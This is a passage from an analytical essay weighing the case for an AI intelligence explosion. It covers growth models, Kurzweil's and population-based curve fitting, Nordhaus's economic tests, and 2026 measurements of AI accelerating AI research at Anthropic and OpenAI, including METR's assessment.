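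The data for the second model are weaker, however, because the same ratio of research computing to training computing is applied to every company and year. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the resulting estimate could be "badly wrong".

The more favourable estimate is also less secure than it looks. Adding the computing used for training to the analysis changed the result, which shouldn't have happened if raw computing power were the right input. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing in another way, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.893. They describe the results of this check as qualitatively similar, but in their model any value below 1 means computing power eventually limits growth. The standard error was about 0.1, so the true value could easily be on either side of 1.

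AI might also get better at learning from small experiments. If a company could learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size, it could run a thousand times as many. But according to Whitfill and Wu, a one-time gain of this kind wouldn't change the conditions for an intelligence explosion, because the AI would have to keep getting better at it.

### The time each round takes

The labour equation treats improvement as continuous, with every small gain in software immediately helping to produce the next. In practice, a company has to design a system, train it and put it to work before that system can help build its successor. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time, and shows that it largely determines whether growth can reach infinity at a finite date.

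If every round takes six months, the company will have completed a finite number of rounds by any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so total capability remains finite, even if the gains are enormous. For example, if a system starts with a capability of 2 and each round squares it, the capability reaches 65,536 after two years and about 4.3 billion after two and a half.

A finite-time singularity therefore requires infinitely many rounds within a finite time, so the rounds must keep getting shorter, and quickly enough that their total length stays finite. Rounds of 1 year, ½ year, ¼ year, ⅛ year and so on take two years in total, but the total for rounds of 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year, ¼ year and so on grows without limit, even though each round is shorter than the last.

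The gains must also add up to infinity, since a series of shrinking gains can stay below some ceiling forever. If Tₙ is the length of round n and ΔAₙ is the gain it brings, Ord's theorem says that growth has a finite-time singularity exactly when

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite.

Easily meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. If round n takes 1/n years, there is no singularity even if each round multiplies capability by 2 to the power of its current level. If round n takes 1/n^1.01 years, there is a singularity even if the gain in round n is only 1/n. Whether growth reaches infinity depends much more on how quickly the rounds shrink than on how much each round improves capability.

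Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time each round of self-improvement takes can get arbitrarily close to zero. Changing the software around a model may take seconds, but improving the main stage of training takes months, and developing new chipmaking equipment can take decades. The faster kinds of improvement would probably run out soon if the slower ones stopped.

In Solomonoff's example, the first doubling of speed takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the last. The table shows how many times faster the machines become with no minimum generation time and with minimums of three months and one year.

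| Years | No floor | Three-month floor | One-year floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 | 8 |
| 5 | – | 512 | 16 |
| 6 | – | 8,192 | 32 |

Once the doubling time reaches the three-month floor, speed grows 16-fold every year. This growth is exponential, so speed never becomes infinite, but the floor delays a thousandfold gain by only about fifteen months, from just under four years to five and a quarter. With a floor of one year, the same gain takes eleven years.

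Ruling out a finite-time singularity does not rule out very fast growth. Kurzweil found infinite growth implausible in a finite world and preferred a model without it. Ord considers it plausible that growth would speed up while AI was shortening the rounds of self-improvement, become a faster but steady exponential once the rounds reached their minimum length, and level off as the systems approached some ceiling.

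Ord also warns against drawing strong conclusions from short-term measurements. If a system improved by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, then 30 percent and so on, it would improve about 310-fold in a year without being on course for infinity. Measured returns could also look low for a while and rise later. He therefore suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times.

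### A smaller explosion

If growth accelerates and then levels off, both sides can claim to have been right. Thorstad disputes the claim that growth will continue until machines far exceed human intelligence. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson distinguish weak and strong versions of the singularity hypothesis, and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* likewise concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement might still change AI's abilities quickly enough to matter for safety.

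Thorstad argues that advocates haven't given enough evidence for an intelligence explosion, but he doesn't claim to have shown that one is impossible. His objections are also not a good reason to ignore rapid self-improvement, because a company whose systems improved tenfold in a few months before reaching a ceiling could get ahead of both its rivals and its own safety tests.

The weaker version is less useful to singularity advocates, many of whom want more than a few years of unusually fast progress. A tenfold gain might produce better medicines but not minds as far beyond ours as ours are beyond a mouse's. Some of the dangers may therefore require less growth than some of the promised benefits.

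### How to measure intelligence

Thorstad's fifth objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources that go into it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a survey in which Thompson and colleagues found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

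Whether gains look linear depends partly on the scale. Ord points out that the Elo scale, which measures chess players' strength, is logarithmic. Ignoring draws, a lead of 400 points gives a player odds of ten to one, and a lead of 800 gives a hundred to one. A program that gains 400 points every decade is improving linearly in Elo but exponentially in its odds of beating a fixed opponent. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that the computer scientist Toby Walsh had raised the same general problem in 2016.

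Reliability is another example. Suppose a system fails at 10 percent of its tasks, then 5 percent, then 2.5 percent. Its success rate rises by 5 percentage points and then by only 2.5, so progress seems to be slowing. But the average number of tasks per failure goes from 10 to 20 to 40, which looks like exponential growth. If the system became perfectly reliable, that average would be infinite, although the system might still be no good at any other task.

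A widely used measure from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, is the time horizon, which is based on how long a human professional would take to do the tasks that a model can complete. It has grown exponentially or perhaps faster, so Thorstad's earlier claim that nobody had offered a plausible measure of performance that grew exponentially is out of date. But Ord notes that an infinite time horizon would show only perfect reliability at the kinds of computer work in the test, not unlimited intelligence.

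These points weaken Thorstad's evidence, but they don't show that AI is improving quickly in the way an intelligence explosion requires. Describing a program's progress as exponential doesn't change how well it plays chess or designs its successor. The most relevant measure for the growth claim is how much each system speeds up the development of the next.

El Louadi (2025) argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that returns are diminishing. Annual research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. This argument has a similar problem, because gains on MMLU had to shrink as the best models approached the maximum score of 100 percent.

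El Louadi also wrote in November 2025 that there was no sign of AI accelerating its own development. That claim is now outdated. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

El Louadi's other claims have held up better. He wrote that people had come up with every major new AI architecture since 2023. But AI had made smaller contributions. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system whose discoveries cut the training time of language models by 1 percent. El Louadi also said that no AI had kept improving itself without human direction. That was still true in August 2026, when Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that humans were choosing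 the research goals and checking the results.

### Knowing what counts as better

A system can improve itself only if it has a way to tell which changes are improvements. Salvaggio argues that current AI has a good way to do this for some kinds of work but not for others. Models have recently become much better at mathematics and coding, largely because developers trained them on tasks where a program can check the result. He points out that METR's estimate relies on tests of the same kind. Progress on such tests doesn't show that a model can choose a good research question, decide what evidence would answer it, or recognize when to abandon an approach. He cites an experiment in which AI agents did badly at these things.

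Salvaggio thinks running more agents won't solve the problem, because they are copies of the same model and tend to converge on the same ideas. He compares this closed loop to a microphone picking up sound from its own speaker, which makes the noise louder without improving the song.

The objection is serious, but a lot of AI research has checkable results. Engineers can measure whether a program runs faster, whether a model needs less computing power to reach the same score, and whether a change to its training improves its predictions. Salvaggio accepts that code is a verifiable task. The labour equation requires only that AI software become more efficient, which is easier to check than whether a system has become wiser or more creative. But AI must also be able to do the researchers' work, including the parts that are hard to check.

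People could continue to supply the judgement that models lack. Progress could still be fast, but human attention would limit it. If judgement took up a tenth of research time and AI did everything else instantly, research would go only ten times faster. Models might also learn judgement from how research projects turn out, but each lesson would take as long as the project it came from, which would set a minimum generation time.

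Ord describes how self-improvement could lead to a lopsided explosion. AI might become so much more efficient that it effectively has almost unlimited computing power, yet still not be better than humans at work that nobody knows how to score automatically, so reaching the top of one measure would not make it superintelligent.

The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks the companies are on the wrong path altogether. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he says that we don't know how to build superintelligent machines, or even whether they are possible. If they are, he says, many key technical innovations are still missing, and making language models larger will not be nearly enough. He calls recursive self-improvement a "rhetorical crutch" that lets the companies avoid explaining where those innovations will come from.

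Newport may well be right that larger models won't be enough, but advocates also expect language models to help find the missing innovations, including designs that might replace language models. Calling this idea an old trope doesn't show that it won't work. Newport's objection would be stronger if the missing innovations required abilities that today's models lack. Ord says that even a model with an infinite time horizon might still lack continual learning, creativity and the ability to learn from few examples. If research on superintelligence depends on these skills, people may have to find out how to build them before AI can take over the research.

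## Long-run growth curves offered as evidence

Some advocates argue from history instead of from how AI research works. They say progress has been speeding up for as long as anyone can trace it, and will reach the singularity within a few decades if the curve continues. Kurzweil gives the best-known version of this argument, and economists have a more careful one about population.

### The law of accelerating returns

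Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that every evolutionary process speeds up, because each stage produces tools that help with the next. He counts technology as an evolutionary process that carries on from biology. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands, and by 1000 AD a major technical change took only a century or two. He estimated that the rate of progress was now doubling every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years' worth of progress at the rate of 2001. (A smooth doubling gives nearer 15,000. The higher figure comes from counting each decade at the rate it reaches by its end.)

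His best data are on computing. He plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy for 49 machines, starting with the tabulators of the 1890 census. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each technology improved quickly and then levelled off in an S-curve, but a new one took over. The doubling time fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to one year by 2001.

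To get dates from this curve, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing capacity. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 20 million billion calculations per second. On his curve, $1,000 buys that much computing around 2023. He expected scientists to have worked out the brain's design from detailed scans by then or soon after, so he predicted 2029 for a machine that could pass for a person. Around 2049, on the same curve, $1,000 buys as much computing as ten billion brains. The world already spent about a trillion dollars a year on computing, a billion times $1,000, so a year's new machines would have a billion times the capacity of the human race. He put the singularity slightly earlier, in 2045.

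*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to Kurzweil's book, gives the mathematics behind his preference for growth that stays finite. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers and N the resources that go into computing. Knowledge grows according to

dW/dt = c · N · W.

If N is constant, W grows exponentially. Kurzweil assumed that N itself grows exponentially, which makes W a double exponential, meaning that its growth rate also grows exponentially. But if better computers attracted resources in proportion to W, the right-hand side of the equation would contain W², and W would reach infinity at a finite date. He rejected this version because matter and energy seem to be finite and because a double exponential fits the data.

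Finite matter and energy are a poor reason to prefer a double exponential to a curve that reaches infinity, because a double exponential also outgrows any finite limit, only later. The fit to Kurzweil's doubling times is a better reason, but not a strong one, because it rests on three rounded numbers. He gives three years around 1930, two years in the late 1950s and one year in 2001. A double exponential that passes through the first and last of these gives just under two years for the late 1950s. A curve that passes through the same two points but reaches infinity around 2036 gives 2.2 years.

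### His dated forecasts

In 2010 Kurzweil rated his own forecasts 86 percent accurate. Becker (2025) reports in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a critical account of the movement, that some independent estimates are much lower.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A computer beats the best human at chess | 2000 | 1997 |
| Drones are common in war | 2009 | Correct |
| A supercomputer matches his estimate for the brain | 2010 | About 2013 |
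| Computers read and understand documents | 2010s | Roughly right, a few years late |
| $1,000 buys the brain's capacity | 2020–2023 | Not on an ordinary personal computer |
| Brain scans double in resolution every year | From 2005 | Little better in 2024 than in 2000 |
| Medicine returns him to a biological age of 40 | 2024 | Wrong |
| AI can do everything a human can | 2029 | Open |

Kurzweil has predicted what computers would be able to do much better than he has predicted changes to brains and bodies. His record on the price of computing is mixed. Becker puts ordinary personal computers at about a trillion operations per second, roughly a ten-thousandth of the level on Kurzweil's curve for 2023. That comparison is a little unfair, because Kurzweil was counting a kind of neural-network calculation that he thought would be at least a hundred times cheaper, and the graphics chips that run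 AI are much faster than ordinary processors. But he also said in the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009) that computing per dollar would rise another billionfold in 25 years. This requires a doubling every ten months until 2034, and an Intel board member told Becker that the cost of a transistor has recently gone up.

Kurzweil's 2029 forecast looked extravagant when he made it, but it no longer does now that OpenAI hopes to fully automate AI research before then. Whether he turns out to be right will depend partly on what counts as human-level ability. *Enthusiasts and Skeptics Debate Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports that the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet him $10,000 that no computer would pass for human before 2030. A machine could win that bet for Kurzweil by holding a convincing conversation. In 2001, however, his idea of human-level ability also included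 moving through the physical world, so an AI that was brilliant at AI research but had no body would not qualify.

A correct date would also be weaker evidence for the law than it seems. Kurzweil thought the most compelling route to human-level software was to copy the brain, but the brain scans this required never became available. He also mentioned a route in which large neural networks would learn language and then read the world's books, which is much closer to what happened.

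Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves had disputed the software step in 2011. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that faster hardware isn't enough and that scientists were unlikely to gain by 2045 the detailed understanding of the brain that might supply the software. Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read his book. Allen and Greaves were right to expect slow progress in brain science, but the slow progress has mattered much less than either side expected, because engineers built language models without that understanding.

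### More people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, starts from the fact that an invention costs the same to discover however many people use it. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions. For most of history, better technology meant more people, not richer ones. So a larger population improved technology faster, and this in turn made the population grow faster:

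(1/p) · dp/dt = g · p / (1 − α)

Here p is the population, g is each person's research productivity, and α measures how strongly output rises with extra labour on a fixed amount of land. The left-hand side is the population's growth rate, so the equation makes that rate proportional to the population.

The historical estimates fit surprisingly well. The world's population was about 170 million in 1 AD and growing by 0.06 percent a year. By 1700 it was 610 million and growing by 0.33 percent, and by 1960 it was 3 billion and growing by 2 percent. Across a million years of data, each extra billion people was associated with about half a percentage point of extra annual growth. Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another, and found faster technological progress in those that started with more people. This comparison helps because two quantities that both rise over time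 will seem related even if neither affects the other.

If such a curve is extended forward, it reaches infinity. Starting from the 1990 population of 5.3 billion, Kremer's estimate implies that this would take about 36 years, until around 2026. Kremer did not expect this to happen. Population growth had already slowed to 1.8 percent a year in the 1980s, when the simple rule would have given about 2.3 percent. In his fuller model, technology eventually improves faster than the population can grow, so people become richer and, as a result, have fewer children.

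### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

The 1960 population model that Thorstad cites as a warning was a similar curve. Von Foerster and his co-authors, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted the formula

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

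where t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the population roughly doubles whenever the time left halves. The denominator reaches zero on about 13 November 2026, a Friday. People would not starve, they wrote, but be "squeezed to death".

They were at least partly joking, but the fit was good. The typical error was about 7 percent, and they gave the date a margin of only five and a half years. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They themselves had to extend the curve only 4 percent beyond their last observation. The formula then held up for decades, as a comparison with later population figures shows (in billions):

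| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

The systems theorist Stuart Umpleby wrote a follow-up in 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", according to his own list of the replies. Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026* that the population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, about halfway to the date.

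Von Foerster and his colleagues explained the formula by arguing that people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population can support faster growth instead of running short of food. They were largely right about the food, but they assumed the birth rate would keep up with technology. It fell instead, which the fact-checkers at Faktoje (2024) give as the main reason the forecast failed. Becker notes that population growth peaked at 2.2 percent in 1963 and was down to 0.9 percent in 2023. The formula required growth of more than 25 percent a year by then.

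By 2000 the world's population had fallen behind the formula because families were having fewer children, not because it had reached a physical limit. The formula then required growth of 3.7 percent a year, which a few countries have managed. Von Foerster's group had recommended an average of slightly more than two children per family, and the world has since come close to that.

The margin of five and a half years was also misleading, because it covered errors in the data but not the possibility that the formula was wrong. *End of the world in 2026?* shows that a formula with a slightly different exponent and a doomsday around 2100 also fits the population figures reasonably well.

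### Milestones and joined S-curves

Kurzweil's list of historical milestones depends on somebody's judgement of what counts as a milestone, a weakness that the population figures don't share. Becker argues that people remember recent history in detail and only a few events from the distant past. If someone lists events from a million, 100,000, 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago, each gap is a tenth as long as the one before, so history seems to be accelerating towards the present. A scholar in 1500 who remembered the past the same way would have thought history was accelerating towards 1500.

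Kurzweil replied that he had found the same trend in lists from fifteen sources. This is a fair answer to the charge that he chose events to fit the trend, but modern authors all look back from about the same date, so their lists may share a bias toward recent events. His computing data are more convincing, since calculations per dollar meant much the same in 1900 as in 2000.

The computing curve, however, depends on a new technology arriving whenever an old one levels off. Becker compares it to the record for human travel speed. On horseback, people could travel at up to about 35 miles an hour. Trains, cars, aircraft and rockets raised the record to 24,816 miles an hour by May 1969, doubling it about every fifteen years through several joined S-curves. If that trend had continued, people would have been travelling at over 360,000 miles an hour when Becker wrote, more than fifty years later,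 but nobody had beaten the 1969 record.

The physicist Theodore Modis thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the early part of an S-curve for an exponential. A logistic curve, the standard S-curve, still grows at 99 percent of the exponential rate when it is at 1 percent of its ceiling, so the two are almost impossible to tell apart at that stage. Modis estimated that a logistic would rise only about another hundredfold from the point where Kurzweil expects the explosion.

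Kurzweil accepts that each technology levels off. But he argues that invention as a whole draws on human ingenuity and ever better tools, which don't run out as food does, and that the limits of matter and energy are more than a century away. Computing does have unusual room to improve. Nordhaus (2017) estimates in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* that the energy needed for a calculation has fallen about ten-trillionfold since the first electronic computers.

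Chip research effort rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, but this only kept the number of transistors on a chip doubling about every two years. If N in Kurzweil's equation stands for that effort, the growth rate should also have risen eighteenfold, and by 2014 the number should have been doubling about every six weeks. The equation has no term for ideas becoming harder to find, and its forecasts for the 2040s depend on leaving this out.

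### Nordhaus's economic tests

William Nordhaus, a Nobel Prize-winning economist, looked in American economic data for signs of an approaching singularity, which he defined as the point at which economic growth passes 20 percent a year. In his model, this can happen only if information technology can easily replace labour and other inputs. If it can't, better computers eventually stop mattering to growth, because people still need things computers can't supply, such as food.

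If a singularity were on its way, productivity growth should be rising, but it peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1 percent a year between 2000 and 2014. Capital should also be growing faster than output, but the ratio of capital to output had slowly fallen since 1960. Nordhaus checked whether official statistics were missing gains from computing and found no sign of them in other industries. The evidence on how well capital replaces labour was ambiguous.

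Two trends did point toward a singularity. Capital's share of national income had risen by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000, and information technology made up a growing part of the capital stock. At those rates, though, the singularity would arrive around 2100 or later, and Nordhaus concluded that it was not near.

The tests are good evidence against the idea that computers were already transforming the economy by 2014. They are much weaker evidence about recursive self-improvement, which is missing from the model. Hanson's *Failed Singularity Model* points out that growth accelerates in Nordhaus's simulation even though the rate of innovation stays constant. The technology in capital improves by 10 percent a year, and growth rises only because capital gradually replaces labour. An AI company whose systems had begun to speed up their own development would barely show up in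 national productivity figures at first. Advocates who promise abundance still have to explain how a software explosion would overcome the slow parts of the economy that Nordhaus measured.

### What a fitted curve can show

Kremer's data are good evidence against the simple view that growth has always been steady and always will be. They also suggest that growth accelerated because of a feedback loop, in which more people have more ideas, which then support more people. The loop broke when wealth stopped leading to larger families.

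Advocates can reply that AI would repair it, because a company that earns more can run more copies of its software, even if people have fewer children as they get richer. Kremer's estimates give this reply some support. To match both ancient and modern growth, he estimated that invention rises with the number of people to the power 1.2 and with existing technology to the power 0.4. In the labour equation, this means a is 1.2 and b is 0.6. Since a is greater than b, growth would run away if machines did the research. But these are rough figures for whole economies, and a may well be lower in a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips.

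A curve can also be useful even if it is wrong about where it ends. Ord's test for such models is whether they fit a large part of the rise better than equally simple alternatives. The 1960 formula passes this test for the forty years in which the population doubled from 3 to 6 billion, so it would have been useful to someone planning schools or farms in 1960.

A curve fitted to the years when a feedback loop is working contains no information about what might break it, so it could not have predicted the slowdown in population growth. The population's growth rate started falling after 1963 and by about 1980 was below the rate the formula required. The total population stayed ahead of the forecast for more than a decade after that, so comparing only the totals would not have revealed the change.

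## What has been measured in AI research so far

Until recently, people arguing about self-improving AI had to rely on models and historical curves. AI companies now publish figures on how much AI contributes to their own research, and in autumn 2026 one of them let outside investigators examine its internal data. The evidence bears on four claims, which people often run together:

- AI helps with AI research.
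- AI makes AI research faster overall.
- The speed-up is itself growing.
- AI improves itself without people.

An intelligence explosion requires AI progress to keep accelerating. Even strong evidence that AI helps researchers doesn't show such acceleration, because AI could take over much of their work with little effect on how fast new models improve.

### What AI does in the laboratories

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives the most detailed figures from a single company. By May 2026, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Infobae's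 *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors daily code per engineer had risen to over 45 times the 2024 level in the third quarter.

Some of this code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes made Anthropic's service more reliable, but the company didn't gain four years of progress, because no one would have spent that long on the job.

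Anthropic also tests each new model by asking it to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. These numbers depend on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading them as speed-ups in real training. The comparison between models is more informative and shows a very large improvement in eleven months. But the task suits AI unusually well because a timer can score every attempt.

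OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes a similar change. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices. Agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, called this more than three days of research output for each human day. But OpenAI measured how long the agents ran, so an agent that spends eight hours failing at a task counts as a full workday.

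Figures on use are an even weaker guide to progress. OpenAI found that median use of its coding agent in the research department rose 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026, but use in customer support also rose 32-fold over the same months. The number of experiments per researcher is a better guide, and in August 2026 it was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. The company notes that its computing power had also grown a lot, so the agents may not be the main reason.

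In November, OpenAI published a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). It estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), success varied widely with the kind of work. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of the checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of the tasks that involved writing inference code, which runs a trained model.

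These results make OpenAI's "research intern" sound less impressive. The company defines an intern as a system that can do clearly specified research work for a human supervisor, including jobs that would take a skilled researcher several days. A system can meet that definition and still fail at more than half of the much shorter tasks that researchers give it.

Even so, there is strong evidence that AI helps with AI research. Two rival companies report that it does, their staff have changed how they work because of it, and the amount of code engineers are producing is hard to explain otherwise.

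### From more code to faster research

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much more research people at Anthropic get done if they produce eight times as much code. He was giving his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree. He treats a researcher's output as a combination of code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. In the simplest version of his model,

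U = M^β

Here M is the factor by which code increased, β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI, and U is the factor by which their total output increased. If M is 8 and β is 0.5, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. U depends a good deal on β, for which Kwa had only the guesses of people he asked. If researchers spent 30 percent of their time coding, their output would be 1.9 times as high, and if they spent 70 percent, 4.3 times as high.

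The answer depends surprisingly little on how well extra code can replace other kinds of work. Suppose that code is of little use without more thinking to go with it. Researchers should then spend less time coding once AI makes it quick. If they produce eight times the code anyway, AI must have made coding far more than eight times faster, which leaves them a lot of extra time to think. Now suppose that code is a good replacement for other work. Researchers should then spend nearly all their time on it, so a much smaller speed-up per hour is enough to explain the extra code. Kwa's results for different elasticities of substitution, with β at 0.5, are:

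| Elasticity | Coding speed-up per hour | Time spent coding with AI | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI. In METR's early 2025 experiment, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when allowed to use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, and AI helps less with the code that matters most, Kwa's estimate falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Researchers may also write code because it has become fun, or build tools nobody needed because they now take ten minutes. Overall, Kwa guesses that coding agents alone have multiplied each researcher's output by about 2.5.

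Research speeds up by less than researchers' output does, because it also needs computing power. Kwa borrows a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is proportional to researchers' output to the power 0.55 multiplied by computing power to the power 0.45. With the same chips, a 2.8-fold rise in researchers' output makes research about 1.8 times faster. Doubling the pace would require a 3.5-fold rise. This explains how Anthropic could say in April 2026 that AI had fallen well short of doubling the company's pace of progress even though its staff were producing far more.

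Anthropic also surveyed 130 of its researchers in March 2026. Their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. People are bad at judging how much AI helps them, and can even be wrong about whether it helps. In METR's 2025 experiment, developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, when it had made them about 20 percent slower. Those developers were inexperienced with AI tools, and the tools were much worse than today's, so AI probably isn't slowing Anthropic's staff down.

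In a report on its own survey of AI users, METR (2026) calls surveys "a flawed but useful complement" to other evidence, mainly because people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities. METR (2026) also reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in February, and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. A new experiment would be better, but according to Kwa, METR couldn't run one because developers were too reluctant to work without AI.

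### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on the overall pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks between August and October and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. They saw test scores for unreleased models, measurements from training, and data on staffing and AI use. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

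Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said 1.3 or 3 times the old rate would not have surprised them.

Outsiders can see only one part of the evidence, an index that combines each model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Anthropic uses its own version of an index designed by the research group Epoch AI. METR found that the scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

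The interval makes the estimate look more precise than it is, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of the tasks varies, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate was 1.4, below the interval. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggested that this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The index also has no natural unit, so it has the same problem of scale as chess ratings.

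METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI had caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, if the pace doubled, AI alone would have made it 1.8 times as fast. The guess is hard to test because nobody can compare Anthropic with an identical company that went without AI for a year. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up.

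In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work in October. By Greenblatt's formula, a real twelvefold gain would have made research nearly 4 times faster on the same chips, about twice METR's estimate. If each line of code were still worth as much as before, 45 times as much code would mean 6.7 times as much output per researcher by Kwa's method, and research would go about 2.8 times faster. That is also above METR's estimate, though just inside its range. It is more likely that much of the extra code adds little.

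The public cannot check METR's main conclusion. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could speed up other AI developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR could not describe its estimates of algorithmic progress or details of bottlenecks. Outsiders would need this information to work out how quickly ideas are getting harder to find, and therefore whether the labour equation leads to a runaway. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, still considers the central finding significant.

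AI has probably sped up AI research at Anthropic substantially. Kwa's calculation from code and METR's from test scores both suggest this, and they use different data. But the published numbers are consistent with anything from a modest gain to a near tripling. They also come from a single company and mostly concern tasks with clear answers.

### Whether the speed-up is growing

The speed-up has grown in one sense, since AI contributed almost nothing to this work a few years ago. But the growth claim is true only if the speed-up keeps growing because better AI builds still better AI.

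A doubled pace does not by itself show this. Suppose a company's pace jumped to 1.9 times normal in October 2025 and stayed there. By October 2026 the company would have made 1.9 years' worth of ordinary progress, the same amount as if its pace had risen steadily from 1 to 2.8 times normal over that year. In the following year, it would make another 1.9 years' worth of progress at the constant pace, but 3.7 years' worth if its pace kept rising at the same rate.

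Twelve months of test scores are not enough to distinguish these paths confidently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone looking only at released models could make a case for a single jump when Mythos arrived, with progress otherwise continuing at the old rate. METR's data on unreleased models make a lasting change look more plausible than a one-time jump. Adding recent unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. But a lasting change could still be a shift to a faster, steady pace. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later increase look larger than it was.

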